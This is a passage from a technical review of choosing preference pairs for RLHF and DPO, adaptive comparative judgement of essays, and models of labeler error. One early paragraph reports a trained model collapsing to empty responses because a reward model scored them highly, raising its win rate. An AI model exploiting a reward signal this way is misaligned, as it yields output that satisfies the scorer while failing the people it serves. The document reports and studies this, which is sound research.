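Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection gives little or no benefit, but their results are even less favourable to it. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeler and model, including all six in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels, the best in the study. When GPT-5 itself supplied the labels, active selection left Qwen2.5-7B no better than its starting version.

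Oh and colleagues report an exception. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with labels from Beaver or DeBERTa, random selection led to large losses on the benchmarks and active selection avoided them. The random runs varied so much that the Beaver figure could come from two nearly unchanged models and one that lost about 28 points. In one example of collapse with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet the win rate rose above 70% because Beaver scored an empty response above most of the original ones.

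But active selection did not reliably prevent collapses. On instruction following with Skywork's labels, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods, and with DeBERTa's labels, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under active selection. Across all combinations, average losses of more than nine points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If the two methods were equally prone to collapse, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. None of these losses occurred with labels from the GPT-5 models, so better labels seem to protect against collapse more reliably than active selection does.

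Active selection was also slow. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random selection. The extra 172 seconds matter a great deal when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but much less when people do. Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for one human comparison, which is longer than the time active selection adds to a whole cycle.

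### Why the results need not conflict

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, and it has little in common with D-optimal selection. It doesn't use the differences between the responses' features, and it favours pairs whose outcome the model already predicts with confidence. Shen and colleagues' largest-gap rule, which resembles this preference for confident predictions, performed worse than D-optimal selection in their experiments. In *ActiveDPO*, an earlier rule of the same family did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B.

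*ActiveDPO* offers an explanation. Early in training, the model's predictions are poor and it orders some pairs with wide predicted gaps wrongly, so the labels correct large mistakes. Later the predictions improve, and most labels only confirm them. These labels change the model little, because when the label agrees with the prediction, the DPO update is about a tenth as large at an implied gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.

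The two studies also measured different outcomes. Shen and colleagues measured how well a reward model ranks responses, while Oh and colleagues measured how a language model behaves after hundreds of updates. Better labels might improve the ranking without changing the behaviour much, particularly if the language model needs only a small adjustment in a direction that almost any pair shows. Oh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and its own responses are varied enough for random pairs to teach the rest.

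### When wide gaps help

By contrast, Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from wide predicted gaps. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 60,000 pairs per rule, and a separate reward model on the same pairs. To label each pair, a large language model scored both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The Llama model's score is its average on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

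| How the rule chooses two of 30 responses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: widest range of possible win probabilities | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Posterior sampling: two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Reversed posterior sampling: a likely best and a likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the 32B and 0.6B versions of Qwen 3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

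Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, reversed posterior sampling and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both measures. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these methods produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the methods' advantage in the language model's average score comes from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the original dataset, and random selection was competitive there.

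The method in the last row needs no labeler, because it assumes that the 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It produced the best language model of all and by far the worst reward model. So a large part of the gain from wide gaps can't come from information in the labels. The language model seems to benefit from training on a strong answer paired with a weak one, while a reward model needs more varied comparisons.

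This also helps explain the difference from Oh and colleagues' results. Melikidze and colleagues predicted the gaps with a separate reward model and began training the language model only after they had collected all the labels. When training began, the language model's implied gap was zero for every pair, so DPO gave full weight to pairs with wide gaps. Their responses came from 30 models of very different sizes, some much larger than the one they were training. Oh and colleagues took both responses from the model in training and used its own predictions to select the pairs.

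A developer training its strongest model is closer to the situation of Oh and colleagues. It has plenty of weaker models to provide bad answers but no stronger one to provide good answers. The results with 30 models therefore apply more to training a small model on larger models' answers than to improving a frontier model.

### Who supplied the labels

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Measure of success | Active selection compared with the baseline |
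|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People, before the experiment | People's choices on new pairs | No significant gain |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | The same reward models | D-optimal rule better |
| *ActiveDPO* | Reward models | The same reward models | Better |
| Han and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment classifier | The same classifier, and drift | Better |
| Han and colleagues, Helpful and Harmless | People, before the experiment | GPT-4.1 | Better than the first pairs in the file |
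| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | The same reward model | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Model judges and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Benchmarks | Better or worse, depending on the rule |

Only two of these eight experiments used people's choices, and people had made those choices before any rule selected the pairs. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would judge selected pairs as quickly or as reliably as random ones.

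Whether active selection is worthwhile could depend on how sensitive people are to differences between the responses in the selected pairs. Asghari and colleagues' simulated labeler is equally sensitive on every pair. If a rule finds evenly matched pairs whose features differ twice as much as those of random pairs, each label should give four times as much information. But if the responses are so different that people find them hard to compare, and their sensitivity is half what it is on random pairs, the information falls by a factor of four, which cancels the gain.

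When the same model supplies the labels and scores the result, an experiment measures how quickly the trained model learns the labeling model's preferences, including its mistakes. Active selection might help it learn the mistakes faster too. These preferences can be far from what people want, as Beaver's preference for empty responses shows.

Asghari and colleagues used a labeling model much larger than the one they trained, so that its preferences would be complex enough for the results to carry over to people. This is a reasonable way to make the preferences hard to learn, but it does not reproduce labelers who disagree with one another, get tired, or become harsher over the months, as visitors to Chatbot Arena did.

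## Adaptive pairing with human examiners

Most experiments on active selection used a model as the labeler, but examiners in education have judged adaptively chosen pairs for more than a decade. They compare students' essays and portfolios, and each piece of work gets its own score, as in the tabular setting. Adaptive pairing was meant to reduce the number of comparisons, but it also made the results look much more reliable than they were.

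### How the method works

In comparative judgement, an examiner looks at two pieces of work and says which is better. A computer then fits a Bradley–Terry scale to all the choices. One attraction is that a strict examiner and a lenient one can agree on which essay is better even if they would mark the essays differently. Alastair Pollitt, a former research director at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, developed an adaptive version and described it in full in 2012.

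*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial with 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools. The examiners worked in rounds, and every portfolio appeared at least once per round.

1. In the first round, the computer paired portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
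3. It then fitted the scale and paired portfolios whose scores differed by about 0.67, which gives the better one two chances in three of winning.
4. It refitted the scale after each round and stopped once the results met preset conditions.

A gap of 0.67 gives about 90% as much Fisher information as an even match, and the examiners found these choices acceptable. The 28 examiners made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. After 17 rounds, Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16.

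### What the reliability figure measures

The figure of 0.95 is a scale separation reliability (SSR). It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences in quality:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the SSR was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

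The formula counts any spread beyond the standard errors as real. If the typical standard error is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.6, the SSR is 0.75. If chance results then double the standard deviation while the standard error stays the same, the SSR rises to 0.94, even though the scores have become less accurate.

### Inflated reliability

In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment simulated the method to check its reliability figures. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that the SSR could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random, so that the correct figure was zero. According to *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer), Bramley also found that a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as an SSR of 0.95.

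Pollitt objected that the simulations did not resemble real assessments, so Bramley and Sylvia Vitello asked examiners to judge 150 real GCSE English essays. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the essays as diary or blog entries of around 500 words. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalysed the data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. In the adaptive study, 18 examiners judged each essay 14.4 times on average. In the random study, 16 other examiners judged each essay 13.3 times on average. Examiners from the adaptive study also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pairing. No algorithm chose the pairs in this "all-play-all" set, so its spread could serve as a check.

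The adaptive study had an SSR of 0.97. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) used the all-play-all set to correct this to 0.82, and reported 0.70 for the random study. In the final version, published in 2019, these two values are 0.84 and 0.72.

These figures suggest that adaptive pairing was still more efficient. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with more data, doubling the number of comparisons would raise a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84. But the random study's scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different ones. The correction also rests on only 20 essays. Hamilton and Tawn report that the scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive study and 1.52 in all the data combined. Putting 1.52 into the SSR formula with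 the adaptive study's standard errors gives about 0.7, no better than random pairing.

The size of the inflation varies. Kimbell reports a test in which two teams of examiners judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics assessments that used the same algorithm, the SSR was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

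*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) collected data from 101 judging sessions in education and other fields. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the mean SSR was 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive ones. Kinnear and colleagues attribute the difference to inflated SSR in the adaptive sessions, but a more efficient method would also have a higher SSR, so this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

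### How chance results become a false spread

Suppose that four essays, A to D, are equally good, so that examiners choose between them at random.

1. By chance, the early results rank A first, then B, C and D.
2. The algorithm pairs neighbours in this ranking. Each pair of neighbours meets three times, and the higher-ranked essay happens to win two of the three. The fitted gap between neighbours is log 2, or 0.69.
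3. The gaps add up. A and D are now 2.08 apart, and the model predicts that A would beat D 89% of the time.
4. That makes a comparison of A with D look uninformative, at 0.099 units against 0.222 for two neighbours, so the algorithm keeps pairing neighbours.

Three direct comparisons of A and D would probably correct most of the error. If D won two of them, every essay would have three wins and three losses, and all four scores would be equal. Even if A won two, the distance between A and D would fall from 2.08 to 1.07. The distance would grow only if A won all three, which has a one in eight chance.

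Among 150 essays of equal quality, about nine would win their first four comparisons by luck. In a Swiss tournament, most of those wins would come against other essays with winning records, which would raise the lucky essays' fitted scores further. The standard errors don't reflect this inflation, because their calculation treats the pairs as fixed in advance.

More comparisons between neighbours would eventually shrink the false gaps, but few assessments go on long enough. De Vrindt and colleagues point out that examiners typically stop when the SSR reaches a target, so an inflated SSR can end an assessment too early.

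Adaptive exams don't have this problem, because the exam board already knows how difficult its questions are. A lucky start can distort the estimate of the examinee's ability without changing the questions' difficulty ratings. In comparative judgement, however, the quality of both items in every comparison is uncertain.

### Changing how pairs are chosen

The simplest remedy is to start with random pairs, so that adaptive pairing begins from better estimates, but this was not enough in the adaptive study of GCSE essays. That study moved gradually from random pairs to informative ones, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and its scores still had about three times the spread of the combined data.

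Another option is to pair essays that are further apart. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who investigated the problem for the company running the software, recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds, or 2.5 with at least 12. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

The table gives a rough answer for essays whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic. It assumes that the computer has exact values for the gaps and the opponents' scores.

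| Pairing | Information per comparison | Rounds needed for a reliability of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 | 0.224 | 10 |
| Gap of 1.5 | 0.149 | 15 |
| Random | 0.125 | 18 |
| Gap of 2.5 | 0.070 | 32 |

The figure of 15 rounds agrees with Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulation, which reached 0.89 after 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5. So the safer algorithm saves about three rounds out of 18, and a gap of 2.5 is worse than random pairing. In practice the estimated gaps are wrong, especially early on, which would make the rows' results more similar. But most of the benefit of adaptive pairing comes from the close pairs that cause the inflation.

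Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, make comparative judgement more like an adaptive exam. Examiners first judge a reference set of 140 to 200 pieces of work without adaptive pairing, and the computer then holds their scores constant. Examiners compare each new piece with a reference piece from the middle of the scale, then with reference pieces close to its estimated score. Because the reference scores are fixed, a lucky win can't stretch the scale. In a real assessment and a simulation, this method took fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing, with no loss of accuracy and no increase in the spread of scores.

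Comparing new work with a reference set seems the best remedy when the same kind of task comes up repeatedly, as in yearly exams. But building the set takes many comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which non-adaptive sessions needed 37 comparisons per piece to reach an SSR of 0.90. The set also goes out of date if the work improves, because once new responses beat everything in it, there is nothing close to compare them with.

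De Vrindt and colleagues start by pairing essays with similar wording and content, then give more weight to Fisher information as judgements accumulate. In simulations based on two sets of essays, this rule needed fewer judgements and reduced the inflation without removing it. Similar essays may differ in quality, so how well the rule works probably depends on the assignment.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

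Hamilton and Tawn change how the scores are estimated and keep the pairs the same. Some correction is necessary even with random pairs, because the best-fitting score for an essay that wins every comparison is infinite. The usual correction is a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. They tested four penalties in simulated assessments of 100 essays over 20 rounds. All four worked well with random pairs, but only the α-adjustment worked well with Swiss pairing.

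The α-adjustment adds a small fraction of an imaginary win and loss between every pair of essays. With 150 essays and α at 0.3, each essay gets an extra 0.002 wins against each opponent. These imaginary results bring widely separated scores closer together, much as comparing A with D would have done. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores for the real GCSE essays.

| Penalty | Adaptive study | Random study | All data combined |
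|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment, the usual choice | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The usual penalty leaves most of the false spread in place. The stronger α-adjustment removes it but seems to compress the random study's scores too much, so the right setting depends on how the algorithm chose the pairs.

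Hamilton and Tawn therefore prefer a bootstrap. It treats the estimated scores as true, simulates 40 new assessments with the same pairing algorithm, measures how far the new estimates overshoot those scores, and subtracts that error from the original estimates. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the bias. Hamilton and Tawn could not try it on the GCSE essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. The bootstrap also assumes that examiners choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the simulations could not test that assumption because they used the same model to generate the choices.

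### Checking with other judges

To calculate split-half reliability, researchers divide the examiners into two random groups, fit a scale to each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. This method does not rely on the standard errors. Across the 101 sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, the median split-half reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.91 for SSR. The difference is partly because each half has only half the data. Correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula would raise 0.79 to 0.88.

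Splitting the judges into two groups after an adaptive session is a weaker check, because the algorithm used both groups' choices to select the pairs that each group saw. Two teams working separately from the start, as with the International Baccalaureate essays, provide a cleaner test but require twice as much judging. Kinnear and colleagues recommend an SSR of at least 0.8 as a sign of acceptable agreement between judges, but they based this on the 64 sessions that were definitely non-adaptive, so applying it to adaptive sessions would be a mistake.

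### Recent work

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its Bayesian model pulls extreme scores towards the middle when there are few comparisons. The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true scores under adaptive pairing if the algorithm keeps choosing some pairs at random. The random pairs guarantee that essays far apart on the scale will sometimes be compared. The proof doesn't establish how accurate the scores are after 14 comparisons per essay.

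In simulations, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best when judgements had low or moderate noise. With very noisy judgements, a rule that chose pairs to separate the essays' estimated scores did better.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a new reliability measure, which compares the spread of the estimated scores with the model's uncertainty about them. It rose with accuracy in their simulations. But like the SSR, it is calculated entirely from the fitted model, so it could be too high if real examiners behave differently from simulated ones. The risk is greatest with the rule that separates scores, because it is designed to select pairs that increase much the same quantity the measure is based on.

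### What transfers to preference labels

Developers should not rely on an adaptively collected dataset to check its own accuracy. A developer who stops collecting labels once the reward model's estimated uncertainty is low enough could stop too early, as could an exam board that relies on an inflated SSR. Holding back some of the selected pairs for testing helps only partly, because the test would also lack the pairs that the selection rule avoided.

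Reward models have some protection that essay scores lack. A reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so later labels on other responses can correct the effect of a lucky win. How much this helps is an open question. The problem may also grow as responses become more alike. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) warns that the SSR may overstate reliability when the true variance of the scores is below 1. It recommends 41 comparisons per item, far more than most responses get.

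False spread could do more harm in RLHF than in an exam, where a teacher may need only a ranking. Multiplying every score by 2.5 has the same effect as dividing τ, the strength of the drift penalty, by 2.5, so the language model drifts further than the developer intended.

A developer can check for these problems by setting aside randomly chosen pairs from the start and having different labelers judge them. With 500 such pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two percentage points. Some of the test pairs should have wide predicted gaps, since a rule that favours close pairs rarely selects them. Suppose the reward model gives the higher-scoring response a 95% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, but labelers choose it in only 80. A 95% chance corresponds to a gap of 2.9 and 80% to a gap of 1.4, so the reward model's gaps are about twice as wide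 as the labelers' choices imply.

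## How labeler errors change the best pair

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers are unpredictable only when the reward gap is small. Real labelers also click the wrong button, stop trying when two responses look alike, vary in skill, and believe the same confident falsehoods. All of these problems make labels less informative, but they affect different kinds of pair most, so they can shift the best choice of pair in opposite directions.

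### Constant flips

Suppose a labeler judges pairs as the Bradley–Terry model describes, but records the opposite choice with probability ε, whatever the pair. The probability of a recorded choice for the first response is then

P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

With a flip rate of 0.2, this stays between 20% and 80% however wide the gap is. Write p for σ(Δ). The slope of P is (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), and the variance of the label, P(1 − P), works out as (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the information about the gap:

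(1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)² / [(1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε)].

Without flips the information would be p(1 − p), so the share that survives is

s = (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε)].

If labelers flip 20% of their labels at random (ε = 0.2), an evenly matched pair keeps 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16), or 36%, of the Fisher information it would give with error-free labels. A pair that the better response should win 90% of the time keeps 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.16), or about 17%.

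Labeler errors remove more information from lopsided pairs because much of that information comes from the rare labels that favor the worse response. In 100 labels on the 90% pair, the labeler actually prefers the worse response about 10 times and records 8 of those preferences correctly. But the labeler also records the worse response by mistake in 18 of the 90 cases where they prefer the better one, so 18 of the 26 labels favoring the worse response are wrong.

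For a reward model with one weight, multiply the information by the square of the predicted gap d. The product peaks where

d(2σ(d) − 1)(2 − s) = 2.

With no flips, s is 1 and the best gap is 2.4, as before. As the flip rate rises, the best gap falls, but never below 1.54.

| Flip rate | Even match keeps | 90% match keeps | Best predicted gap for one weight | d² × information at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
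| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.4 | 0.439 |
| 5% | 81% | 61% | 2.0 | 0.270 |
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 1.8 | 0.183 |
| 20% | 36% | 17% | 1.7 | 0.086 |
| 30% | 16% | 6% | 1.6 | 0.034 |

The overall loss of information matters more than the change in the best gap. At a 20% flip rate, a developer who keeps choosing gaps of 2.4 needs a third more labels than one who switches to 1.7, but even the one who switches needs five times as many as with perfect recording. Very obvious pairs lose the most information, with only 4% left at a gap of 4.

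Ignoring the flips when fitting the reward model also makes the estimated weight depend on which pairs the developer selects. At a 20% flip rate, a true gap of 0.5 looks like 0.30 and a true gap of 5 looks like 1.36. The order is still right, but the estimated weight is 59% of its true size with pairs that have a gap of 0.5, and 27% with pairs that have a gap of 5. A developer who knows ε can remove this distortion by fitting P instead of σ(Δ).

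Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters by flipping labels in four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely "noise invariant", which is too generous at the lower end of that range because guessing scores 50%. For example, a model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it ends up at 55%.

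Obvious pairs are poor for training when labelers flip choices, but they are good for measuring the flip rate. On close pairs, a labeler who flips 20% of choices looks the same as one who never flips but has a sensitivity β of 0.6. At a gap of 5, the first labeler's recorded choices favour the better response 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the second.

### Extra errors on close pairs

The Bradley–Terry model already predicts near-random choices on close pairs, but labelers may do worse than it predicts. Two similar answers take effort to compare, and some labelers will give up and pick one at random.

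As an illustration, suppose the chance of giving up is e^(−Δ) for a gap of Δ in favour of the better response. It is 100% for an even match, 37% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Picking at random is the same as flipping half the time, so the earlier formula applies with ε equal to half this chance. (The calculation treats each pair's ε as known.)

| Gap | Labeler gives up | Information about the gap without extra errors | With extra errors |
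|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.235 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.197 | 0.068 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.028 |

The best pair for measuring a gap now has a gap of about 1.3 instead of zero, so an attentive labeler would get it right 79% of the time. For a single weight, the best predicted gap rises from 2.4 to about 2.6, whereas constant flips lowered it. The exact figures depend on the assumed e^(−Δ), but any extra errors that become rarer as the gap widens favour easier pairs.

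This matters most for learning trade-offs, where the best pairs would otherwise be exact ties between very different responses. If labelers give up on exact ties, a developer should look for pairs with large opposing differences where one response is still moderately better.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in robots that learn by asking people which of two movements they prefer. Volume removal, a common rule at the time, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. If a robot knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, the rule might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical movements get the highest possible score under this rule, although the person's answer would reveal nothing.

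They use expected information gain instead, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and ball-tossing, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

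Volume removal is a weak baseline, however, because identical options can satisfy it. In simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Information gain also accounts only for errors that its model of the person includes, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If that model is plain Bradley–Terry, nothing in the method discourages pairs on which labelers give up.

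An "about equal" button helps with close pairs. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, a person chooses the first option with probability σ(Δ − δ), the second with probability σ(−Δ − δ), and "about equal" otherwise, where δ is the smallest difference the person notices. With δ = 1 and a gap of Δ = 1, the person is right 50% of the time, wrong 12% and undecided 38%, whereas without the button they would be wrong 27% of the time. With the button, each answer gives 0.273 units of information about the gap, compared with 0.197 without it. Developers who discard ties, or never offer them, may therefore be losing useful information.

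The method can also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, from the question's expected information. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop once no remaining question has enough expected information to outweigh its penalty. A developer could use the same approach to avoid pairs that are informative but slow to judge.

### Labelers who differ in reliability

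Some labelers make more mistakes than others, and a developer can estimate which ones from the labels. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) gives each labeler a reliability η, the chance that they record the true preference. Its model, Crowd-BT, is the flip formula with a separate ε = 1 − η for each labeler.

The information from a label on an even match is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the labeler's error rate, so a labeler with an error rate of 0.5 contributes nothing. A labeler with an error rate of 0.8 is as informative as one with 0.2, because the developer can reverse the choices. An error rate that high might occur if someone misread the instructions and kept marking the worse response.

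Crowd-BT's active version chooses a pair and a labeler together, based on the expected information about the two items' scores plus γ times the expected information about the labeler's reliability. Raising γ shifts the choice from pairs whose order is uncertain toward pairs whose order is already clear, which test the labelers. In simulations with γ = 0, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the method gave too many pairs to bad labelers.

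Chen and colleagues also tried the method on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. The table shows how many labels each version needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy.

| Share of best accuracy | Random | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,150 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 95% | 5,350 | 700 | 850 | 2,450 |
| 98% | 7,250 | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 |

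Most of the saving appears even at γ = 0, when the method gives no weight to learning about the labelers. The extra testing at γ = 5 helps only at the highest accuracy. These labelers were mostly reliable. When Chen and colleagues used all the labels, modelling reliability raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.8%.

A labeler can also be unreliable because of low sensitivity (a small β), which moves the best pair to a larger gap d. In the one-weight case, the information depends on β only through βd, so a labeler with β = 0.5 gives as much information about the weight as one with β = 1 if the gap is doubled from 2.4 to 4.8. Unlike flips, low sensitivity doesn't lower the maximum information, as long as the candidate pool contains pairs that are far enough apart.

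*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) accounts for labeler sensitivity in a D-optimal design. One label adds β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix, where p = σ(βw·z), β is the labeler's sensitivity, w is the vector of reward weights, and z is the difference between the two responses' features. The method picks the pair and labeler that most increase the matrix's determinant. It also lets sensitivity vary by topic, since a labeler may notice differences between legal answers but not between music recommendations.

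A less sensitive labeler can be more informative than a more sensitive one. On a pair with a gap of 4, a labeler with sensitivity β = 2 almost always picks the better response and gives 0.0013 units of information about the gap. A labeler with β = 0.6 gives about 20 times as much. But the developer would learn even more by showing the more sensitive labeler a closer pair. At a gap of 1.2, that labeler gives 0.305 units, 11 times as much as the less sensitive labeler gave at a gap of 4.

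Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should include people from other fields when collecting labels on legal questions. That conclusion relies on their model's assumption that non-lawyers' mistakes are random. If non-lawyers instead prefer whichever answer sounds more authoritative, a reward model trained on their labels will learn the same preference.

In a simulation with 1,000 labels and five weights, choosing both pairs and labelers gave an average error of 1.25. Choosing only pairs gave 1.48, choosing only labelers 2.16, and choosing neither 3.30, so most of the reduction in error came from choosing pairs.

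The result was different on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of several models' responses. Liu and colleagues sorted labelers into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and trained reward models on 5,000 labels. Each reward model then picked the best of two to four responses, and the table shows the average human rating of its picks.

| What the design chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
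| Pairs and labelers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Labelers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing only the pairs did slightly worse than random selection, possibly because an informative pair loses its advantage when it goes to a labeler who can't judge it. Choosing both the pairs and the labelers did best, but beat random selection by a point or less. The comparison favors this method, because Liu and colleagues estimated the labelers' sensitivities before selection began, so the 5,000 labels don't include the work of measuring them.

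Labelers who disagree may also want different things. A model that fits one reward function and a reliability score for each person would count a minority's consistent preferences as errors. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, each group's preference or each person's.

### When to repeat a question

Labeling a new pair is usually better than labeling the same pair again. If errors are independent, a second label gives as much information about the pair's gap as the first. But a reward model has to learn about many directions, and the second label only measures the same one again. In the five-pair pool used earlier, the second label on pair C added half as much to the D-optimal gain as the first.

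Chen and colleagues simulated this choice for 100 items, with 4,000 labels from 100 labelers who on average flipped a third of their labels. The table shows the share of item pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order.

| How the 4,000 labels were spread | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80.4% | 89.4% |
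| 200 pairs, twenty labels each | 74.9% | 81.0% |

Labeling new pairs worked better than collecting repeat labels on the same pairs, even though the labelers were poor. Repeat labels also barely improved the estimates of labeler reliability, whose correlation with the true values was about 0.96 with one label per pair and 0.97 with twenty. Two people need not judge the same pair because Crowd-BT can identify a bad labeler from choices that conflict with the overall ranking.

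Repeating a question still makes sense in some cases:

- The pair is much more informative than anything else in the pool.
- The developer needs a reliable test set. On obvious pairs with a 20% flip rate, a perfect reward model agrees with 80% of single labels but with 94% of majority choices among five labelers.
- The developer wants to know how often labelers disagree about the same pair.

A developer who collects several labels on a pair should keep them all for training. Replacing three labels on an even match with the majority choice loses a quarter of their information, because a 2–1 split then looks the same as a 3–0 split. In the reading test, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the ranking gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods Chen and colleagues compared.

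### Shared error

Repetition averages out mistakes that differ from one labeler to the next. But if a pair contains something that misleads everyone, such as a wrong answer written with great confidence, labelers respond to Δ + b instead of Δ, where b is the shared error.

If a pair has a true gap of 1 and labelers share no error, one labeler picks the better response 73% of the time, and a majority of eleven does so 95% of the time. If the shared error b is −2, the apparent gap is −1, so one labeler is right 27% of the time and a majority of eleven only 5%. More labels then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. This is worse than a difference labelers can't see, which would leave their choices near 50%.

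If b varies between pairs with variance v, the variance of an estimated gap after n labels is roughly

v + 1/(np(1 − p)).

More labels shrink only the second term. With v = 1 and an even match, the standard error is 1.18 after 10 labels and 1.02 after 100, and it never falls below 1.

Whether new pairs help depends on what causes the error. If b is unrelated from one pair to the next, new pairs average it out. Suppose a developer learns a trade-off from a total of N labels on roughly even pairs, with m labels per pair. The variance of the estimate is approximately proportional to (4 + vm)/N. With v = 1, reaching the same precision takes 2.8 times as many total labels with ten labels per pair as with one.

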